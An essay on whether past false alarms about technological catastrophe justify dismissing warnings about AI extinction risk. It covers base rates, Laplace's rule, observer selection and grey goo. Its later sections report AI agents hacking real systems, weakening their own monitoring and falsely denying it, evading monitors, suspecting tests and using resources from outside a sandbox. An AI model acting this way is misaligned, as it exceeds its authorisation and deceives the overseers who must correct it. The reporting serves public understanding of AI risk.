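A book published in 1994, seven years after the Montreal Protocol, included the destruction of the ozone layer among exaggerated environmental fears, but ozone destruction is one of the 28 real risks. Twenty-eight of the 88 cases appear in *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, a collection from the American Council on Science and Health. According to the collection, the people raising the alarm in some cases knew, or should have known, that there was no risk. Only two of the collection's 28 cases, saccharin and food irradiation, met the test for a false positive.

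Of the four cases, the swine flu scare of 1976 came closest to a mistaken warning of catastrophe, since the epidemic never came. In January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. A member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. The government suspended the campaign after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because doctors had found that a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, was affecting one vaccinated person in every 100,000 to 200,000, compared with fewer than one in a million among everyone else.

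But swine flu was a natural virus. In another of the four mistakes, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 because of southern corn leaf blight, a natural crop disease. Saccharin and food irradiation are technologies, but nobody expected either to destroy a society. The study therefore contains no false alarm about a technological catastrophe.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised the study for calling risks real by treating regulators' deliberately cautious upper bounds as true values, a mistake people also made with the collider figures, and for treating claimed statistical associations as proven causes. The list gives his criticism some support, since it includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring, as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider it safe in normal amounts. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might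 classify the cases differently.

The definition also kept the total low, because an alarm that regulators ignored could not count as a regulatory false positive, however baseless it was. Counting all 11 such alarms as false would raise the total from 4 to 15, or 17 per cent of the 88, but at least one was justified, since it concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that gave many women pelvic infections. If the 32 uncertain cases also turned out to be harmless, the total would be 47, more than half the list.

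Hansen and Tickner's evidence supports the claim that people who complain of overregulation often choose bad examples. It doesn't establish their broader conclusion that false positives are rare compared with warnings that governments ignored. Nobody sampled warnings in general, so the 4 false positives in 88 cases can't be used to estimate how often warnings are false.

### Hazards recognised too late

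The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes on hazards that governments were slow to act on. According to Agriculture XPRT's *Late lessons from early warnings*, the fourteen cases in the first volume, from 2001, included asbestos, benzene, the ozone hole and mad cow disease. The second volume has twenty cases, including lead in petrol and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, according to IISD (2013), a sustainable development institute. The British factory inspector Lucy Deane warned of the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not complete its ban until 1999.

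The editors chose these cases in the opposite way from the clippings, looking for warnings that governments should have heeded. For the first volume, they also asked industry for examples of needless precaution but found none suitable. Hansen and Tickner wrote their chapter to fill that gap.

Most of the hazards in both collections build up over years in workers, patients or lakes, where officials can measure the harm and change course. Hansen and Tickner argue that overregulation often does little lasting damage because regulators can soon notice and reverse it. That seems reasonable for food irradiation, but it is little help in judging a risk that could destroy a society in a single event. A society that ignored a true warning of that kind might have no chance to learn from the mistake. Acting on a false warning might also cost far more than labeling saccharin.

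Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, reassessed 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 with a generation of further evidence. His sample was less slanted because Edward Lawless had chosen the cases for a 1977 book, before the evidence on many of them was in. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not. Warnings that came from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were right more often than those from officials or campaigners. The amount and tone of press coverage were unrelated to whether a warning was valid.

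Even so, Mazur's rule has important exceptions. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* warned about the pesticide DDT, wrote as a journalist and citizen, not as a research scientist. Mazur's cases were also all about health risks, most of them far smaller than a catastrophe.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a full dataset of past warnings of technological catastrophe. For one to be useful, researchers would have to choose warnings without regard to how they turned out, for example by including every one printed in certain journals in a given decade. They could then record who gave each warning, what mechanism the person proposed, how likely the person thought the disaster was, and whether anyone acted on the warning.

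### Laplace's rule and the choice of cases

Without such a dataset, a base rate depends heavily on which cases someone decides to count. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a simple rule for estimating a rate from a short record. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that, before any trials, every rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally plausible. In effect it adds two imaginary trials to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it did not, so the estimate stays above zero even when the event has never happened.

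The table applies the rule to five sets of warnings. The first three are illustrations, since nobody has established that there were exactly fifty warnings or exactly five. The last uses Will Petillo's list, in *Memetic Judo #1*, of doomsday warnings with wide expert support. He counts the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war as real dangers and the Malthusian population crisis as false. He wrote the list from memory and says his interpretations are subjective.

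| Cases counted | Right | Total | Chance that the next one is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All warnings of technological catastrophe | 0 | 50 | 1/52, or about 2 per cent |
| Expert warnings only | 0 | 5 | 1/7, or about 14 per cent |
| The same five, if one was the ozone warning | 1 | 5 | 2/7, or about 29 per cent |
| Mazur's health warnings | 18 | 31 | 19/33, or about 58 per cent |
| Petillo's list | 3 | 4 | 4/6, or about 67 per cent |

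The arithmetic is the same each time, so the whole difference between 2 and 67 per cent comes from the choice of cases. Including old newspaper jokes lowers the figure, and including only warnings that scientists took seriously raises it. The result also depends on whether one counts disasters that happened or warnings that were right. In the ozone rows, the warning was correct but no catastrophe took place, so a count of disasters gives zero.

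Small samples are weak evidence. Even if a third of expert warnings were right, five in a row would be wrong about 13 per cent of the time. The 14 per cent in the second row comes mostly from the two imaginary trials that Laplace's rule adds, one right and one wrong. A common alternative adds half a trial of each kind and gives about 8 per cent.

Counting disasters instead of warnings gives another kind of base rate. The blog post *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts events since 1500 that killed at least 1 per cent of the world's population within a decade. There were 11, or about 2 per century, and all were wars, famines or epidemics. Events that killed 10 per cent were about ten times rarer, which implies a 5 per cent chance of one in the next 25 years. Records from earlier centuries are incomplete, so the true rates were probably higher.

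The post points out that none of the many technologies people have introduced has been a catastrophe on this scale by itself. But that depends on how one classifies causes, since the Second World War counts as a war even though factories supplied its weapons. The post recommends asking whether a new technology shares features with past causes of mass death, such as a virus's ability to copy itself.

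Laplace saw the limits of his own rule. He calculated from 5,000 years of sunrises that the odds of another one the next day were 1,826,214 to 1, then added that the odds were far greater for anyone who understood why the Sun rises. Similarly, when a warning describes a mechanism that can be checked, checking it is more informative than counting past warnings. In 1942 the record of past warnings could have suggested a starting guess about whether a bomb would ignite the air, but Bethe's calculation was far better evidence.

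### Disasters that leave no observers

Landau-Taylor remarks that civilisation has not been destroyed so far, but a disaster that killed all observers would leave nobody to record it. The resulting distortion in the evidence is called observer selection. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that the Earth's survival for nearly four billion years therefore gives a false sense of security. Even if vacuum decay wiped out a typical region of space every 10,000 years, anyone alive to think about it would be in a region that had escaped by chance.

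They looked for evidence free of this problem and found it in the date when the Earth formed. Suppose disasters strike regions of space at random, with an average wait of τ years. The chance that a region escapes for *t* years is then

e^(−*t*/τ)

If natural disasters often sterilised planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because few regions of space would survive long enough to produce later ones. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using an estimate of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that if such disasters happened more than once every 1.1 billion years on average, fewer than one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed so late. They concluded that these disasters happen at most about once in a billion years. This limit also applies to the risk from colliders, which imitate natural collisions,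 but not to the risk from nuclear war or engineered microbes.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that the same effect makes people underestimate natural risks such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a simple model. Suppose that a catastrophe in the distant past had probability *P*, and that if it happened, humans would still have appeared with probability *Q*. Among all the histories that contain humans, the share that includes the catastrophe is

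*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50 per cent and *Q* is 10 per cent, the share is 0.05/0.55, or about 9 per cent. People who estimated the risk from how often histories like their own included the catastrophe would therefore put it at less than a fifth of its true value.

Critics reject this reasoning. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that observer selection does not bias estimates based on the historical record. *Against Anthropic Shadow* describes an imaginary planet where catastrophes can change the colour of the sky. People who still see a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer past catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. But they can already see from their records how many catastrophes there were, so the colour of the sky gives them no further evidence about the risk.

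The disagreement is about whether our own survival counts as evidence. A species that has lasted ten centuries might think it equally likely that its risk of extinction is 10 per cent or 1 per cent per century. The chance of lasting that long is about 35 per cent at the higher risk and 90 per cent at the lower. If survival counts as evidence, the probability of the higher risk falls from 50 per cent to about 28 per cent, but it stays at 50 per cent if survival doesn't count because the species could only have observed that it survived.

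A story by the philosopher John Leslie supports counting survival as evidence. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and they all miss. He would not be alive to notice if they had hit him, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a forum post, applies observer selection to old predictions of doom, though its author later worried that the argument was "too clever". Observer selection does little to explain why most past warnings of technological catastrophe did not come true. Ozone loss, computer failures and most epidemics would have left many survivors to record them. Among the seven cases, only a burning atmosphere or a collider disaster would almost certainly have killed everyone. The evidence that neither could happen comes mainly from nuclear physics, and for colliders also from stars that have survived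 billions of years of similar collisions.

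## The argument from past false alarms applied to artificial intelligence

Since 2023, people have mostly used the argument from past false alarms against the warning that artificial intelligence could escape human control and kill everyone. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* reprints the statement.

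The warning reached a much wider public in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, repeated it online. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads its work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, called Coxon "correct" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

### The argument in four steps

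The crude version of the argument goes from one old scare straight to the conclusion that AI is safe. A better version, put together from what several critics have written, has four steps:

1. Many people, some of them experts, have warned that a new technology would end the world, and it never has.
2. AI resembles earlier technologies in the ways that matter.
3. The people who warn about AI have interests or temperaments that would lead them to warn whether or not the danger was real.
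4. Their warnings are therefore weak evidence, and people should assume that the danger is small until someone demonstrates it.

Andreessen contributes most to the first and third steps. He sorts the people who warn about AI into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after the campaigners who won alcohol prohibition in the 1920s and the smugglers who profited from it. His Baptists sincerely fear AI, and his Bootleggers hope regulation will protect their companies.

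One supporter of the second step is Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he says there is "nothing qualitatively different" between AI and earlier technological revolutions. He adds that AI researchers have a long history of expecting human-level machines too soon.

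LeCun also argues that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs, a historical argument that would hold even if the warnings were true. The claim is one step in his reasoning as laid out in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which used language models to break podcast interviews down into chains of reasoning. Countermeasures did follow on the railways, but often only after decades of fatal accidents. People can learn this way only if some of them survive, which is why the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose view the paper contrasts with LeCun's, replies that an existential risk gives no second chance.

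The most detailed comparison with a past false alarm is McKenzie's (2023) *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?*, a guest post for the Pessimists Archive newsletter. He compares Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who thinks that superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone, with the biologist Paul Ehrlich. Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted famines on a scale that never came. The world's population has since grown from about 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion, and food production has grown faster.

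McKenzie's best point is that false alarms can do harm. Fear of overpopulation helped bring about forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, so precaution isn't automatically the safe choice. He also asks by what date Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong. That is a fair question, because Yudkowsky's warning depends on a machine that nobody has built yet, and waiting can't refute it until somebody does. But the comparison with Ehrlich is little evidence about whether Yudkowsky is right, because Ehrlich gave dates for his predictions and harvests showed that they were wrong.

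### Older fears of thinking machines

People feared thinking machines before computers existed. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper that machines were evolving much as animals do and would one day rule people. He called, at least half jokingly, for "war to the death" against them. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country has destroyed its machines.

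In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing argued that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people, who should then expect them to take control. He referred his audience to *Erewhon*. In 1960 Norbert Wiener wrote in *Science* that a machine may pursue a goal too fast for people to step in, so they should be sure they have given it the goal they really want. Arthur Samuel, who had written a famous program for playing draughts, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and only carries out its programmers' intentions.

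Andreessen's remark that AI is not alive and has no goals is close to Samuel's reply. Neither really addresses Wiener's worry about machines that carry out instructions too literally, which a machine can do without a will of its own.

Critics often treat the age of the fear of AI as a sign that it is a myth. Andreessen traces it to Prometheus and *Frankenstein*, McKenzie notes that evil machines have been in science fiction for over a century, and the Daily Maverick essayist points out that the Pessimists Archive has alarmed clippings about AI dating to the 1950s. But science fiction is sometimes right. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, thirty-one years before Hiroshima. Turing's warning was also conditional, and for decades no machine came close to meeting the condition. The confident predictions of that period came from optimists such as Herbert Simon, a founder of the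 field, who wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

### Coffee, tobacco and crying wolf

In 2024 some people were comparing fear of AI with old attacks on coffee. They argued that kings and alcohol sellers had denounced coffee, which turned out to be safe, so AI would be safe too. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that people had also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. In his view, anyone who uses old panics as a guide has to show that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers, and nobody had done so.

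He added that a past false alarm should hardly change a listener's estimate of the danger if the speaker went looking for one, because the speaker would have found one whether or not AI is dangerous.

Alexander also noticed people on his own side arguing the same way. He had once liked a story that the AI researcher Stuart Russell tells about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows only that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, which was already well known.

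His reply is weak where he says that many prophecies of mass death have come true, because he names the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS without showing that anyone prophesied them. Baldwin did foresee the bombing of cities, but a reader on Astral Codex Ten reports an acquaintance's objection that none of the three was predicted far enough ahead to count as a long-term forecast. The ignored dangers Alexander cites also resemble the coffee scare in that none of them threatened everyone at once.

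In *The Doomers Were Right*, the blogger algon33 goes further and argues that the people in the usual anecdotes were often correct. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and writing did reduce the need to memorise long poems. Coffee houses did shelter political opposition, and Charles II of England tried to close them in 1675 for that reason. Some of the other claims, such as that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, have no evidence behind them. The essay is a good answer to the claim that worriers are always wrong. But it deals almost entirely with social change, and its author thinks most of the changes were worth having, so it offers no example of a correct warning of extinction.

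Other critics exaggerate old fears to compare them with fears about AI. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo told the DealBook Summit in December 2024 that people had considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. The railway fears concerned people on or near trains. Early alarm about electricity was largely about shocks and fires, which were real dangers. In 1889 the lineman John Feeks died on the overhead wires in Manhattan in front of a crowd.

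At the same event, the journalist Kevin Roose said people were starting to discount warnings about AI because companies kept releasing new systems and the world hadn't ended. But the people giving the warnings mostly hadn't said that those systems would end the world, so its survival doesn't count much against them. OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for nine months in 2019 because it feared fake news and spam, not extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, estimated in 2023 that AI would overtake human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can show that his forecast was wrong until 2043.

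Some proposals went too far. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, classed models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations as possible existential risks if badly misaligned. Meta had already released a model above that level for anyone to download. Such a low threshold was easy for later critics to attack, even though a proposal to regulate something isn't a prediction that it will cause a disaster.

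### Grey goo

Of the false alarms that critics of AI warnings cite, grey goo is the closest parallel, because an expert raised it and described a mechanism that could threaten the whole planet. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler imagined a molecule-sized machine that builds a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. After 36 doublings in ten hours, there would be about 69 billion machines. If they never ran out of material, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Drexler knew that they would run out, but he thought that tough machines able to feed on living things might destroy the biosphere first.

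In April 2000, a *Wired* article by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made famous the idea that tiny self-copying machines could consume the biosphere. Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics as technologies whose products might copy themselves, and proposed that people give up the most dangerous lines of research. The same year, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated that the heat from such machines would make them detectable. To warm the planet by only about 4 degrees, they would have to spread so slowly that consuming the biosphere would take around 20 months, which would give people time to notice.

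In 2004, Drexler retreated from his 1986 warning for an engineering reason. He and Chris Phoenix argued that a molecular factory could be a fixed machine, no more able to run wild than a printer. Because nobody would need to build a machine that fed itself and roamed free, they thought the accident he had described was very unlikely, though someone might still build such a machine on purpose.

Like Drexler, who warned in 1986 about "grey goo" (self-replicating nanomachines that could consume the biosphere), many people who warn about AI know their subject, reason from theory about machines that don't yet exist, and describe a process that speeds itself up. These features were not enough to make Drexler's warning reliable, so a clever argument from an insider is not sufficient reason to accept the warning about AI.

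Grey goo is a poor comparison for AI because of what people are building. Nobody has made a self-copying machine of Drexler's kind, and no large industry was trying to. Drexler could drop his warning because useful nanotechnology didn't need machines that copy themselves. The equivalent for AI would be systems that answer questions and never act, but companies are building systems that act on their own for long periods because customers want them. Grey goo's mechanism is closer to that of mirror bacteria, which would also copy themselves and have few natural enemies.

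### Other reference classes

The record of past inventions is only one possible starting point for an estimate. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a 2023 paper that Freitas-Groff, who wrote it, calls rough and non-academic, collects several such starting points. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. The table gives his figures for human extinction within fifty years of the arrival of superhuman AI.

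| Cases used for comparison | Lowest and highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Known threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0 to 0.06 per cent | 0.005 per cent |
| AI systems so far | 0 to 0.1 per cent | 0.07 per cent |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6 to 6.3 per cent | 3.9 per cent |
| Animal species after a more capable species arrived | 0 to 67 per cent | 6.7 per cent |

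The argument from past false alarms relies on the third row, where the figures are not negligible. Freitas-Groff used the version of Laplace's rule that adds half a trial of each outcome to the record. His lower figure corresponds to about 81 threatening inventions counted individually, and his higher figure to about seven broad categories. Either way, the estimate comes mostly from the rule, since no invention has yet caused human extinction. The record is also too short to prove much. If each of 81 inventions had carried a 5.5 per cent chance of killing everyone, there would still have been about a 1 per cent chance that none of them did.

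The 67 per cent in the last row comes from the large animals that died out soon after people reached their part of the world. The dispute is over whether AI belongs in that class.

Freitas-Groff combined the classes in different ways and got a chance of extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from 0.03 to 4 per cent. These averages are well below the 10 per cent within a decade that Anthropic's head of alignment gave, but still above zero. His average estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would end up controlling were much higher, at 16 to 26 per cent.

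Long-range forecasts of technology have a poor record, with some overestimating growth and others underestimating it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives an example of each. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a levelling-off curve to Internet use and expected it to settle at around 72 per cent of the population, but in the United States it has since passed 90 per cent. Early on, fast growth that will continue looks much the same as fast growth that will level off.

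The political scientists Fisher and Severini put the heavier burden of proof on people who expect AI to transform society. They cite estimates that research is becoming less productive in many fields. But in November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably because AI was helping with the research. The estimate covers only one company and a short period, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

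Caution about long-range forecasts also applies to the critics, because their claim that AI will turn out like earlier inventions is one too.

### Belief and self-interest

The evidence that people sincerely fear AI is much better than the evidence that anyone feared telegraph wires. On 14 September 2026 President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. If he meant that nobody believes in the danger, he was wrong, because people were warning about it before there were chatbots to advertise. Sean Goedecke points out that Yudkowsky has been publishing on the subject since at least 2008, and that AI researchers have used "p(doom)", for the probability of catastrophe, since around 2010.

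*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) gives a more careful defence of the suspicion that alarm is a form of marketing. In the classic sociological account of a moral panic, the authorities and the press denounce a marginal group. Luccioni and LaCroix call the AI panic an inversion of this, because the heads and investors of AI companies are warning about their own products. In their account, saying that a product could destroy civilisation advertises its power and so supports the company's market value. Expensive licensing rules could also keep out smaller competitors. Meanwhile, the public pays less attention to the industry's use of energy, water and other people's work.

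This is a plausible account of what companies gain from alarm, but Luccioni and LaCroix don't measure whether warnings raise a company's value. They also describe protests in several countries and temporary bans on building data centres, which suggest that fear hurts companies too. The account fits employees less well than executives. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, which could slow their own employers down. The writer Andrew Doyle adds that safety researchers have resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings. He accepts that failed prophecies have made people jaded, and mentions an ecologist who said there would be no humans left by 2026. But he thinks warnings from people with the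 researchers' credentials deserve a hearing.

People who offer reassurance about AI also have interests at stake. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*), and LeCun runs a company that is betting on a rival approach to language models. In the ozone dispute, DuPont had the most money at stake, and it doubted a warning that turned out to be true.

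Expertise doesn't settle the question either, because the experts disagree. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, both signed the 2023 statement. Nearly all the relevant physicists agreed that the Large Hadron Collider was safe before it started, but there is no similar consensus about advanced AI. Fisher and Severini also question how far technical knowledge helps, since even people who know today's systems well can say little for certain about systems that don't exist yet. They quote Hinton's suggestion that he worries more than others because he is "mildly depressed".

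### How much of the mechanism anyone can test

Nobody has a calculation for AI like the one Konopinski, Marvin and Teller made for the atmosphere. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes the complaint that people who quote odds are giving "their gut feeling". Like Compton's three in a million, these odds measure a person's doubt rather than a property of the machine, but they are far higher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI laboratory 10 per cent can be shorthand for great uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane or a drug. Great uncertainty isn't reassuring, and nobody has been able to write down a safety argument that would lower the number.

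Parts of the mechanism can still be checked. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment from early 2026, concluded that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, that would require AI to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Companies and testers reported on several of these abilities later that year.

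*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic judged that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

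In October, ABC News reported that, according to OpenAI, two agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the software monitoring them. One then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Two days later, METR reported that a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had found several ways for an agent to avoid it.

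These reports show that models sometimes go beyond what people have authorised, and that this can include interfering with oversight. They don't show that any model wants power or intends to harm anyone. In the break-ins, the models were doing the hacking that the test had asked for, but against the wrong targets. Luccioni and LaCroix make a related complaint about a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got into the AI platform Hugging Face. They argue that talk of "rogue" agents presented the company's security failure as a quirk of its software. They are right that the company was responsible, but a company can be careless while its model also does something nobody intended.

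Testing is also getting harder. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment test. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, a problem Rowe and Martin did not face in their experiments on mice. Good results are therefore weaker evidence than they used to be.

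A model that escaped would still need a way to kill everyone. A scientist at the RAND Corporation writes in Scientific American that his team considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate warming of the planet, and found extinction very hard to bring about. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000 alive. However, the team could not rule out extinction. A permanent loss of control would also be a catastrophe even if most people survived it.

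LeCun doubts an earlier step, that the present kind of AI will become capable enough. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he said that language models can invent new things only in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

McKenzie's 2023 claim that nobody was anywhere close to building a superintelligent system was safer then than it is now, and results from paid work do not fit it well. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, most of which a computer can't mark, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

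### What could settle the dispute

Koçak and colleagues offer some evidence on what divides the two sides. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from the Lex Fridman podcast. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the pairs. About 40 per cent of the underlying disagreements concerned what causes what, 26 per cent concerned forecasts, 19 per cent present facts and 11 per cent values. One podcast's guests aren't a fair sample of experts, and language models did the sorting, but the result suggests that experiments could narrow the dispute, because few of the disagreements were about values, which more tests would do little to settle.

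In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) recalled being afraid of shapes in his dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people have turned on the light and found real creatures. The analogy is not evidence, and critics would say that he is still mistaking clothes for creatures. But they agree with him that people should look closely at AI systems.

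Governments have not settled on a view. In early November President Trump told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails on AI as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

Precautions are already making it harder to judge whether warnings about AI are false alarms. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days. If companies and governments do much more than that and no disaster follows, people will disagree about whether the precautions were needed, as they still do about the Year 2000 problem.

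Researchers can prepare for that argument by recording what models do when the safeguards are weak, much as someone could have kept unrepaired computers running into 2000. Anthropic has begun to do this by putting several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computer system for tests, and counting how often they used passwords or files from outside it. According to Help Net Security, Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of the scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1 per cent. The drop could mean that the newer model is safer, but Anthropic also found that its output expressed suspicion of being tested more often than that of other recent Claude models.
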